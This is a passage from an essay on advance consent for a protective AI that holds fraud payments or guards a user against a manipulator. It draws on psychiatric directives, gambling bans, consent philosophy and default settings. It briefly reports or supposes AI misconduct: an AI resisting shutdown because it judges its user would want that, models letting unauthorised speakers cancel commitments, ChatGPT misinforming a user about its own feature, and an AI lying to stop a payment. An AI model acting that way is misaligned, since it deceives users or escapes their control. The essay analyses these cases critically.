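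Many patients seem to favour binding advance consent. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought an advance care plan should stand even if the patient no longer agreed with it during an episode, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it. Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. "It gives back the power to me," commented one supporter who had already given staff permission to detain them.

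Half of the 65 opponents who gave reasons had practical worries, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the document. Two in five thought their judgment during an episode could still be valid. One said that mania made them happy and productive, and expected a psychiatrist to push for a directive that covered it anyway. An undecided respondent asked how anyone could know that the patient had not written the directive under the influence of somebody who had befriended them for money. In case B, that person would be the online friend offering to help with the settings.

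Only about 6% of the mailing list completed the survey, and the question may have encouraged agreement because it opened with the statement that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But many of the respondents who gave reasons had relevant experience, as 62% of them had spent time in hospital for their mental health. Supporters were also somewhat more likely than opponents to have experienced compulsory detention (36% against 25%).

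However, the 77% is not evidence of support for similar contracts with a protective AI, because most respondents assumed that a directive would apply only after illness had taken away their capacity to decide. The user in case A is frightened and misinformed, but would probably pass a legal test of capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts meant to hold even when the person is most likely legally competent, and Gergel and colleagues call a model that ignores capacity the most controversial type. A protective AI would need that model, but would use it to delay a payment for an hour, which is much less intrusive than forced medication.

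Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, and the rules were revised in 2020. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals who had worked with such directives and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was more autonomy. One patient had used the directive to rule out a hospital where they knew too many people. Another never became dangerous enough to meet the usual legal test for compulsory care, so they could get early help only through a directive. Sometimes patients accepted treatment voluntarily once they remembered what they had asked for.

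Most of the trouble was in getting directives acted on at the right time. One directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and the patient who wrote it admitted that it was hard to tell when normal excitement was turning into mania. When another patient's sister rang to report that things were going wrong, staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. Within a few weeks it was clear that she was right. In a third case, ward staff learned of a directive a week after admission, although the patient had used it to ask for immediate medication. These interviews probably make directives look better than they are, since people who dislike the idea rarely write one, but even people who were broadly in favour reported these failures.

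Getting a court's permission is slow, too. According to Scholten and colleagues, it can take more than four weeks, while van Melle and colleagues note that a crisis can develop within days. They favour a special procedure in which the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

Few patients use the system. The Dutch health ministry's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024) records 250 new directives in 2023. Courts authorised compulsory care on the basis of a directive about three times a month that year, or in roughly one in 400 of the 15,655 decisions on care authorisations of all kinds. Some directives may have prevented the crises they were meant for, which would keep the number down, but bureaucracy seems to be a large part of the explanation. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*,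 report that critics call the 2020 law a "bureaucratic monster" and that it has not yet reduced coercion. The government has since drafted a bill to simplify the law. The bill's explanatory memorandum, *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, proposes changes to the tools that give patients a say, which include the directive, and mentions a need to record patients' wishes earlier.

A protective AI could avoid much of this, because it can check a trigger in seconds and will not lose the document. But the safeguards that slow the Dutch procedure, such as the independent doctor and the judge, also protect the patient from someone who wants to misuse the directive. Acting quickly is easier to justify when the intervention is short and the user can recover from a mistake.

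### Gambling bans that people impose on themselves

Self-exclusion from gambling has attracted far more people: by 2025, more than half a million had registered with GAMSTOP. Signing up takes a few minutes and requires no doctor or court, and most people who do it presumably know from experience what they are trying to prevent.

Gamblers often get around self-exclusion. In 2019 the BBC found that they could get past GAMSTOP, the UK's online self-exclusion scheme, by changing some of the personal details they gave. Unlicensed foreign casinos also advertise themselves as "not on GamStop" to attract people who have excluded themselves. Any protection that covers only some channels is open to similar evasion. For example, a fraudster who learns that a user's bank holds payments can ask for gift cards instead.

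Voluntary casino bans may help people even when enforcement is unreliable. Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues (2010), in *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, questioned 113 people who had barred themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most had reduced their gambling, yet half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after enrolling got in. The researchers credited the benefit more to the act of enrolling than to enforcement. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to enrol when their gambling is at its worst, so it is hard to know how many would have cut down anyway.

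If enrolling is what helps, strict rules on leaving matter less than they seem to. Regulators have still taken these rules seriously, and have moved away from the extremes. Missouri at first banned people for life, but later let them apply to leave after five years. Australia's national register, BetStop, lets people choose any period from three months to a lifetime. To leave early, they must complete the first three months and then declare that they have spoken to a counsellor. The wait and the involvement of another person make it hard to leave on impulse.

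### Contracts with money at stake

The best evidence on whether binding oneself in advance works comes from commitment contracts, in which people put up their own money and lose it if they fail. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared these contracts with ordinary rewards among 2,538 employees of an American pharmacy chain and their friends and relatives. Some could earn $800 for giving up smoking. Others had to deposit $150 and would get it back, plus $650, only if they quit.

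| Offer | Accepted it | Had stopped smoking for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help only | – | 6.0% |
| Reward | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| Deposit and reward | 13.7% | 10.2% |

The deposit did worse overall because hardly anyone agreed to it. Among people who would accept either offer, the deposit's estimated success rate was 13.2 percentage points higher than the reward's. Binding commitments therefore seem to work well for the minority who want them. A developer who offers only a strict contract may protect fewer people than one who offers something milder.

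Uptake was better for a savings account in the Philippines that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. Customers could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of 710 people offered the account, 28% opened one, and after a year the average balance among all 710 had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. The bank allowed early withdrawals in an emergency but required proof, such as a hospital bill. A protective AI could likewise require evidence for an override, since a manipulator can easily give the user a reason but has more trouble supplying proof.

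### Trusted Contact in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already asks some users for consent in advance through its Trusted Contact feature. The feature addresses suicide risk, not manipulation, but its designers had to answer many of the same questions.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes how an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm in the user's conversations, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they think the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in. The message contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

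OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describes the trigger more narrowly, as talk of suicide. OpenAI also promises there that no conversation will go to human review under this feature unless the user has received the notice. The feature therefore does nothing without the user's knowledge, and a person checks the automated flag before anyone else is told. A false alarm can still do harm, because the user may not have wanted this relative or friend to know.

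Users can remove their contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves, so Trusted Contact is a form of advance consent but not a Ulysses contract. A user who sees the notice could presumably delete the contact before the review ends. That leaves a gap for someone determined to hide how they feel, but a version that nobody could switch off might attract very few people, as the $150 deposit did.

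People also have to know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports that the journalist, her editor and several other users they asked had never received an alert about it. A colleague then opened a new account, and the app didn't mention the feature during setup. When she asked about it, ChatGPT said it could see no such feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the journalist insisted. The test was slightly unfair, because the colleague was using voice chat, where the feature isn't available. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest the feature when someone typing to it seems to be in serious distress. The company also said that adoption had been good, but gave no numbers.

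By then it may be too late for the consent to be useful. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, said that members of her focus groups had asked for something to set up while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so someone who has never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact. Fraud victims can be similarly hard to reach once the call has begun. The caller in case A will probably tell the user to keep the matter secret, and an AI that first proposes an advance instruction at that moment is only giving a warning.

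### An advance instruction for case A

The user in case A might write the following in January, months before the call.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | "Use this instruction if I try to send £500 or more to someone I have never paid before, during a call with a number outside my contacts or less than an hour after one." |
| Action | "Hold the payment. Tell me that you are holding it and why, and offer to ring my bank on the number printed on my card. Don't cancel the payment or hide anything from me." |
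| Delay | "Keep holding it until I have been off the phone with such callers for an hour. If I still want to pay then, let it go." |
| Override | "Release it sooner only if my bank, reached on that number, sees no reason to wait, or if my daughter agrees after speaking to me. My telling you that I am sure is not enough." |
| Withdrawal | "I can cancel or weaken this instruction whenever I like, but the change takes effect 24 hours later." |
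| Expiry | "This instruction ends after 12 months. Before then, show me every payment you held and ask whether I want to renew it." |

The trigger uses only facts that the phone and the bank can record. The AI does not have to decide whether the caller sounds dishonest or the user sounds frightened, so it avoids the arguments over early signs that troubled the Dutch patients. In return, the user accepts some false positives, such as a plumber who rings to ask for a £600 deposit and gets it an hour late. A fraudster who knew the limit could also ask for £499, so the user might prefer to apply the limit to the total paid to new recipients within a day. It is hard to imagine an equally clear trigger for case B, since one such as "If I start giving money to a movement" would cover every sincere convert.

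The AI takes the mildest action likely to stop the transfer. It calls the bank itself because a fraudster may give the user a false number. It also needs the bank's cooperation, since merely asking the user to wait doesn't hold them to their earlier instruction. The safest arrangement would be to lodge that instruction with the bank, because a caller could persuade the user to uninstall the AI.

The delay lasts an hour, as in the Reserve Bank of India's proposal, but here it starts only when the user hangs up, which the user can do at any time. A fraudster therefore can't get round it by staying on the line or ringing back. After the hour, the decision is the user's again, even if the AI still thinks it is a mistake.

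The override clause makes this a Ulysses contract because it tells the AI to disregard the user's own assurances for a while. An override is necessary because the user may need to pay for a relative's urgent treatment. Like the Philippine bank, it requires something hard to produce under a caller's direction, here a conversation with somebody who hasn't been listening to the caller. The daughter should have to accept the role, as a Trusted Contact does, and the AI should tell her only that it is holding a payment. She can shorten the delay but never extend it. One respondent in the survey by Gergel and colleagues feared committing to a directive because their family was very controlling, and this limit prevents such a family from using the role to hold payments longer.

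Without the withdrawal clause, a fraudulent caller could tell the user to switch the protection off. Making withdrawal take effect after a day stops this from working in most phone frauds, and the user can still withdraw without giving a reason. If the user asks for a stricter instruction, the AI can apply the change at once.

An expiry date addresses a common worry about psychiatric directives, that they go out of date. By next January, the user may have started a business and be paying new suppliers every day. One Dutch patient had learned from each episode what to add to the directive. Most people writing an instruction about fraud have no earlier episode to learn from, but they can use the list of held payments when deciding whether to renew. If every payment on the list was to a legitimate payee, such as a plumber, the user may want to raise the limit or let the instruction lapse.

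## Whether prior consent removes the manipulator's advantage

An AI that follows such an instruction will hold the payment in case A while the user demands that it let the money go. The argument that it may do this is short:

1. Interfering with someone's choices for their own good is wrong because they have not authorised it.
2. In January, the user authorised the AI to hold payments like this one.
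3. So the AI may hold the payment now, although it could not have done so without the instruction.

If the argument works, the AI is not being paternalistic when it takes an action the user named and consented to in advance. Consent also allows it to respond more quickly and forcefully. In the invented example, a loss of autonomy worth 30 units raised the threshold for blocking from 30% to 52%. A user who has agreed to the block arguably loses none of that autonomy, so the AI could block at 30% again.

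The AI also can't avoid taking sides, which supports the argument. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, treats an AI agent as a player in a contest between a person's different selves. An agent that books a meeting on its user's impulse has sided with the impulsive self against the one with longer plans. Similarly, an AI that releases the payment sides with the user on the phone against the user who wrote the instruction. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that when a person's surroundings will predictably capture them, refusing the changes they then ask for protects their agency.

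### Consent that was flawed from the start

A user may agree to an instruction without understanding what living with it will be like. *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) discusses a woman on a rope-swing trip who told her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she begged him not to, and he pushed her anyway. She was glad afterwards, but Sun thinks he wronged her. Sun argues that irrevocable consent requires much more knowledge than ordinary consent, just as shoppers look harder at a sweater they can't return. The woman could have watched dozens of videos of the swing without learning how frightened she would be.

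The AI can meet this objection by asking the user to consent to less. A user can agree to an hour's delay knowing little more than that some payments will be late, but to agree to a year of filtering they would need to know how their friendships and beliefs will develop. Sun also holds that people who know enough for ordinary consent, but not for irrevocable consent, have given valid permission until they withdraw it. The AI can therefore rely on the instruction until the user objects.

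A manipulator may also have persuaded the user to consent. In case B, the friend could help the user write an instruction to hide messages from relatives who "don't understand". In a discussion of Christiano's essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai describes the same danger on a much larger scale, where people fall for bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Dai guesses that failures of deliberation, including this one, will reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guesses about 20%, but he too leans towards "paternalistic" restrictions on some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible.

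A developer could adopt such a restriction by refusing to bind users to anything more than a short delay. Before hiding anyone's messages, the AI should wait and ask the user again when they are away from whoever suggested hiding them. This would stop a manipulator who phones the user, but one who has been the user's friend for several months can probably get the user to give the same answer both times.

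Consent can also distort the evidence of whether a person still agrees. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to something now narrows a person's later choices. For example, if people share their financial data, algorithms trained on it may restrict their access to credit. Similarly, a user who agreed in January to a filter on political messages will by September have seen only the messages it let through, so their failure to object is poor evidence that they still agree.

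### A later self with good reasons

People can normally withdraw consent whenever they like. In Dougherty's *Fickle consent* (2013), Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear, then loses his nerve on the day. The friend may not pierce it, even knowing that Alfred always regrets losing his nerve. Respect for autonomy doesn't explain this by itself, because following a past decision is as much self-rule as following a present one. Dougherty's explanation is that a rule favouring present refusals serves people best, since it keeps their options open and reduces mistakes about whether they consent.

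Dougherty allows exceptions for binding contracts and for people who refuse in an unsuitable state of mind, such as an Odysseus whom the Sirens have driven mad. The user in case A may well qualify, since they are panicked and wrong about who is calling. Case B is closer to a variant by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which "Subtle Sirens" leave Odysseus perfectly calm and rational but make him want to spend his life listening to them. Dougherty thinks a crew that kept him tied up would in effect be kidnapping him, but the audience at a philosophy conference voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up.

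Sun would respect a refusal even from someone who is panicking. She sets a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it, because acting on somebody's body without permission is a serious wrong and holding back usually isn't. That reasoning is weaker in case A, where the user may lose their savings if the AI holds back. Sun also limits her argument to consent about the body and accepts that people can irrevocably give away property, so her view is compatible with a binding instruction about money.

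Philosophers have debated whether earlier decisions should bind a changed person, mostly in connection with advance directives, which are instructions people write about their medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin (1986) defends them (he is not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism). He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives by their own values, and a life includes any years of dementia. He concludes that doctors who respect a patient's autonomy should follow the directive, even if the patient now pleads for something else.

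He tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while of sound mind, the doctors should give him the blood, because he is still in charge of his life and has changed his mind. If an accident has deranged him, giving him the blood would violate his autonomy.

Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, replies that people are bad at predicting how they will feel. They tend to overestimate how much illness will harm their well-being, and many dementia patients adapt to a life they once dreaded. Patients' concerns also change, and they may forget the values behind the directive. Dresser therefore wants limits on directives, and in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient still enjoys life. *Personhood,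 Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* answers that people constantly make decisions without knowing the outcome, so overriding a directive for that reason is paternalistic.

Dresser and Ronald Dworkin disagree about dementia, but they would probably agree that the user's past decision should not prevail in case B. Dresser looks to the interests a person has now. Dworkin lets a past decision prevail only over someone who has lost the general capacity to live by their values, and the user in September has not. He suggests that choices radically at odds with someone's earlier values may be a sign of lost capacity, but he is writing about people with dementia. If that test applied to everyone, every sincere convert would be judged to lack capacity.

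His theory supports holding the payment in case A less than one might expect, because a frightened person still has that general capacity. He even says that people sometimes exercise autonomy when they give in to temptation. But he says competent adults are free to make poor investments as long as others do not deceive them, and the caller is deceiving the user. The lie about the bank is therefore a better reason to hold the payment than the user's fear.

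A defender of January's instruction could instead argue that the user in September is, in the relevant sense, someone else. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants the peasants to have them. He signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit says most people think anyone of sound mind can release others from a promise made to them. But the wife might still feel bound if she thinks this older man has replaced the young man to whom she made her promise.

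Neither view of personal identity lets a protective AI in the wife's position use the user's January instructions to overrule the user in September. If the user is still the same person, they can change their mind. If they are a different person, January's user was giving orders about somebody else's money and friendships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* reports that even Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who give earlier selves considerable authority, think letting one person run another's affairs would violate the second person's rights.

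### The off switch

A manipulator who knows about the instruction can tell the user to cancel it, or try to cancel it by addressing the AI directly, as a caller on speakerphone or a friend in a group chat could.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested how language models handle commitments in chats with several people. Larger models tended to let whoever was speaking release them from a promise made to someone else. A written policy on who could release them removed most of these errors. Smaller models made the opposite mistake. They accepted a valid cancellation, then lost track of it and treated the promise as still in force. Letting them reason first cut this error from 67% to 33% in one model and from 53% to 9% in another, but it made unauthorised releases more common when there was no policy.

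Both mistakes matter here because one lets the fraudster switch off the protection and the other prevents the user from doing so. The paper recommends recording who a promise is owed to, its status, and who changed that status. Such a record can keep an outsider from cancelling the instruction, but it can't help when the user sincerely asks to cancel it because the caller has convinced them.

### People who never agreed

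The user's consent doesn't bind anyone else, but the AI's protections can still affect other people. A plumber may have to wait for a deposit, and the AI may move an honest friend's messages to a folder.

One reply is that nobody has a right to another person's attention. People ignore calls from unknown numbers without asking the callers, and they can let an AI do it for them. This is a good answer to a stranger who wants to be heard, but a weaker one to a plumber whom the user owes money. It also doesn't cover other harms the AI might do. For example, a user's right to ignore a friend's letters doesn't allow them to authorise the AI to tell relatives, falsely, that the friend is a fraudster.

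The number of users who consent also matters. An honest preacher loses one listener if one user screens them out, but may have no way left to reach an audience if a million users have the same AI, even though each has consented. Developers therefore have to consider the people they shut out even when every customer is satisfied.

### Permission to lie

Suppose the user had instructed the AI, "If I am about to send my savings to a stranger, tell me whatever will stop me." The AI could then invent 300 victims of this caller with the user's consent. People sometimes agree to be deceived, for instance when they buy tickets to a magic show.

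But it is very hard for a user to knowingly give an AI permission to tell whatever lie works. The AI can't describe the lie beforehand without spoiling it, and a user who never notices the lie can't judge later whether to withdraw permission. The permission would also weaken the AI's true warnings, because a caller could accurately say, "Your AI is allowed to lie to you about this," and the user would have no answer.

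A narrower permission, to pretend that the bank's payment system is down, avoids some of these problems but achieves very little, because an AI that can openly hold the payment doesn't need to lie. The lie is useful mainly when the AI can't hold the payment, and the AI is then trying to control the user through deception, as the caller is.

The AI can't rely on the user's later gratitude either. Sun describes a surgeon who wrongs a patient by performing cosmetic work the patient has refused, even though the surgeon correctly predicts that he will love his new nose.

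### The dilemma of revocation

If the user can cancel the instruction instantly, it fails when they most need it, because the caller will have them cancel it. If they can't cancel it at all, the AI will disobey them. That might be tolerable for an hour, but in case B the AI could overrule a calm adult for months. Nobody could correct the AI when it was wrong, either.

The most useful compromise is to have a cancellation take effect only after a delay. This works when the manipulator's influence is likely to fade before the delay ends, as with the caller in case A. But a user's wish to cancel can outlast the delay without being well founded. In case B, the delay might have to be a year to outlast the friend's influence, and a delay that long is hardly different from having no right to cancel.

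Requiring a second person's agreement helps most when the question is factual, such as whether a call is from the bank. In case B, the user's sister may know no better than the user whether the movement is good, and she has her own reasons for wanting the user to go back to how they were. The user might also choose someone in the movement as the second person. Parfit's example shows that this arrangement can also put the second person in a difficult position, since the wife has to disappoint her husband either as he was when she married him or as he is now.

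Expiry dates make the user reconsider the instruction, which partly answers Dresser's worry about forecasting. But they don't help during a call, and a patient manipulator can wait for the date or talk the user out of renewing.

Together, these devices make the dilemma manageable in case A. For a short, fixed time, the AI can ignore a request to stop if facts the user specified in advance show that the instruction applies. It should immediately obey every other request to stop. No similar combination works in case B, because anything strong enough to resist the friend would also trap a user who had changed their mind for good reasons.

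### Present wishes and wishes on reflection

Dai and Christiano have argued about a more general version of this problem. Christiano distinguishes what people say they want when asked from what they would want after ideal reflection. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, draw a related contrast between the long-term preferences people express and the immediate desires they often regret. An AI that served what the user would want on reflection could in theory disregard a manipulator's changes to the user's stated wishes.

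Dai thinks both respecting a user's mistakes and optimising directly for the user's true goals have serious drawbacks. An AI that respects mistakes will do worse than one that optimises directly, and unaligned AIs can exploit the difference. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where a human can keep up only by handing every move to an AI of their own. But an AI that optimises directly may resist being shut down by its user if it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running.

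Christiano replies that if an AI is well calibrated and understands people well enough, it should be right on average when it refuses correction. But he suggests that, for robustness, people may want AIs to accept correction in every case, even where they wouldn't prefer this on reflection. That caution seems wise for a protective AI, because its estimate of what the user would want on reflection could be wrong, and Christiano allows that a person's reflective self might even have values opposed to their present ones.

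Advance consent gives the AI a third option, following a decision the user actually made. This is easier to check than a guess about what the user would want on ideal reflection, provided the AI doesn't stretch the decision to cover other cases. Ronald Dworkin likewise argues that a patient's past decision has authority only if the patient actually made it with the present circumstances in mind. It isn't enough that the choice would fit their character. So an AI given an instruction about bank transfers in January can't also block the friend on the grounds that the user would surely have wanted that at the time.

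Even a real decision may be a mistake. Dai warns that people who ask AIs to protect them from value drift may be unable to tell such drift from moral progress. The Russian's arrangement looks admirable partly because many readers share his concern for the peasants. A young landowner who feared becoming too generous could sign the same kind of document to make sure the peasants never got anything. It would work equally well for him, and his wife would have just as much reason to keep her promise.

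Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this choice the "Anchoring Problem" for personalised AI advisers. An adviser that "drops anchor" preserves the values its user started with, while one that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever the user values now. Lang argues that the AI should reason with the user about whether a change is a lapse or a genuine revision, and should expect a radical change to have a radical justification, such as a transformative experience.

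In case B, the AI could show the user the note they wrote in January and ask what has changed. The user might realise they can't explain the change, or might give an excellent answer. The friend may have coached them, and joining the movement may itself have been a transformative experience, so the conversation won't reliably expose manipulation. But it lets the user consider the view they held in January, and it leaves the decision to them, since they will live with the consequences.

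### What consent changes

Consent affects each of the four sources of the defender's disadvantage differently.

| Source of disadvantage | Effect of consent | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manipulator can use any means | Reduces it, by permitting stronger open measures but not lies | The AI can hold the transfer while the user objects | The AI can remind the user of January's wishes, but must stop if asked |
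| The manipulator needs only one success | Reduces it when success depends on an act that the AI can hold | The user has to stay convinced for an hour after hanging up | Little changes, although a large gift could wait |
| The AI's mistakes hurt its own user | Leaves the harm, though the user has accepted some of it | An honest payee gets the money late | The user may lose a good friend or a sincere conviction |
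| The AI needs the user's trust | Reduces it during the emergency, but the AI needs trust to obtain and renew consent | The AI doesn't have to win an argument during the call | The user may see the old instruction as a trap and remove the AI |

In case A, consent removes the objection that holding the payment is paternalistic. The AI gets the hour it needs without deceiving anyone, and the caller's freedom to lie helps them much less if the user has time to ring the bank. In case B, the user can withdraw the permission as soon as the friend has won them over, so the friend keeps nearly all of the advantage. This difference gives manipulators a reason to adapt, and a fraudster who learns that payments are held for an hour may instead spend six months befriending the user.

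## Default settings and opting out

Advance consent protects only people who give it, and most users of a protective AI will probably never write an instruction like the one for case A. Many won't open the settings. Their protection will depend on the default, the setting that applies when the user makes no choice. The British broadband company Sky launched a web filter in November 2013 that customers could switch on. A year later, only 3% of its existing customers had done so, according to Advanced Television's *Sky Broadband Shield now default* (2015).

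### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) describes three reasons why people stay with a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People often treat it as advice, assuming that whoever set it thought it was the best option. They may also come to see it as something they already have, so that what they would lose by switching matters more to them than what they would gain.

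Users of a protective AI may take its default settings as advice and be misled. Someone who finds blocking switched off may conclude that ordinary people don't need it, when the developer only wanted to avoid complaints about false positives.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out with opt-in versions of the same choice. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. If a protective AI had a million users, a gap that size would mean that 270,000 of them were protected, or not, because of a decision by the developer. But the effect varied a great deal. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and reversed in two. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no measurable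 difference, though few of the studies varied it much. (Chile once went from letting people refuse organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement.)

The average may be too high, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed more than 400 results on nudges in general, and their correction reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. They gave no separate figure for defaults and considered the evidence on the broader category inconclusive.

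If half of all users would switch on a protection themselves, making it the default would raise the share who have it on to about 81% if the effect is 0.68, but only to about 61% if the effect is 0.23.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero hides real effects, because the collection mixes very different things. One result in the collection comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served larger portions. The correction also assumes that effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so it implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired, which may exist but which nobody has seen. A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, put the effect of defaults alone at 0.58, but it had only 14 results, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00.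 It seems safe to say that defaults often matter but that nobody can predict how much a particular one will, so a developer would have to measure the effect of its own defaults.

### Britain's broadband filters

The British government considered making internet providers block adult content unless customers opted out, but dropped the plan after a consultation in which only 35% of the parents who responded favoured it, according to Out-Law's *ISPs told to encourage consumers to use parental controls*. In 2013 the four largest providers agreed instead to ask every customer whether they wanted a filter.

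The broadband news site ISPreview (2015) reported that BT interrupted its existing customers' browsing until they chose whether to use a filter. Sky instead emailed customers who had joined before its filter existed, and switched the filter on for those who didn't reply. By June 2015, 6% of BT's customers used a filter, compared with 30–40% of Sky's, according to ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). New customers had to say whether they wanted a filter, with "yes" already ticked, and most still said no. A default can evidently fail when people have to look at it and don't want what it offers.

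Sky (2015) reported that 70% of the customers it had contacted now used some filtering, and the other 30% had refused it or turned it off. Jackson (2015) noted that a similar figure published earlier that year covered only customers who had not already made a choice. Sky argued that people want filtering but miss the chance to switch it on, because they ignore emails and pop-ups when they are in a hurry or don't trust them. That is probably true of some, but when the regulator, Ofcom, asked parents why they didn't use filters, about half said they preferred to talk to their children or supervise them in other ways, and four in ten said they trusted their child. Sky's 70% must also include people who never noticed the filter, such as couples without children who never tried to open a blocked site.

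Sky's filter stayed on for customers who never checked their settings. When someone reached a blocked page, Sky invited the account holder to change the settings, but a lodger or a teenager could not change them. The owners of blocked websites had no say either, and many learned of the block only by accident. The Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* reports more than 1,300 successful complaints about sites blocked by mistake, including those of a watchmaker and a dressmaking agency. At least 59 sites offering support after domestic violence or sexual abuse had been blocked at some point. When the group tested about 9,000 Scottish charity websites, at least one provider blocked roughly 50 of them (well under 1%), including a site that helped young women who had survived rape.

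The Open Rights Group campaigns against these filters, so it had reason to look hard for mistakes, but its records show that providers were slow to correct them. In 2018 providers took eight days on average to respond to a report, 27% of reports went missing, and home broadband customers had no right of appeal. The group also cites a 2017 Oxford Internet Institute study that found no convincing evidence that filters shielded young adolescents from upsetting experiences online, so high uptake doesn't prove that the filters protect them.

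Politicians had mostly talked about pornography, but the providers' filters also came to include categories such as alcohol, drugs, religion and politics. A protective AI's filters could expand in the same way. If a developer switched on a fraud filter for everyone and later added "extreme movements", it would cover the friend in case B without any user having asked for that.

### Apple's tracking prompt

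In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. A user who does nothing is not tracked. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) cites an early industry estimate that at least 41% of users agreed to tracking, so many people leave a protective default when an app asks them to.

The change seems to have reduced fraud, presumably because criminals had less personal data. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) compared American areas with more and fewer iPhone users and found that the change significantly reduced fraud complaints, particularly those involving misused personal information. An early version of the study, by Bian, Pagel and Tang (2023), estimated that complaints in the average area fell by about 3% if 10% more people disallowed tracking. This is better evidence of benefit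 than any available for the British filters, and few of the people who benefited are likely to have chosen the setting to prevent fraud.

### Four ways to set the default

A developer can leave protection off unless the user chooses it, turn it on unless the user refuses it, or require the user to choose at set-up. It can also use tiers, with warnings on by default and blocking only for users who ask for it.

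| Design | Can silence count as consent? | Who is left unprotected? | Can a manipulator talk the user out of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off unless chosen | The AI does nothing, so it needs no consent | Everyone who never looks, including many who would want protection | There is usually nothing to switch off |
| On unless refused | Only if the user knows about the setting and can easily refuse | People who refuse, perhaps after one annoying false alarm | Yes, if refusing takes effect at once |
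| Required choice at set-up | Nobody can stay silent, but a hasty click means little more | People who click "no" to get the phone working | Yes, by helping with the set-up or by having the user change the setting later |
| Tiers | Warnings hardly need it, and for blocking silence means no | People who ignore warnings and never asked for more | Warnings yes, but a block the user requested can take time to cancel |

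Silence can sometimes express consent. If the user's sister writes that she will book a restaurant unless she hears otherwise by Friday, and the user reads this and doesn't reply, she may go ahead. The user knew what silence would mean and could easily have refused. Someone who took Sky's email for spam didn't know that Sky had asked a question or how it would interpret silence. Leaving a blocking filter on may still benefit them, but the developer can't claim that they agreed to it.

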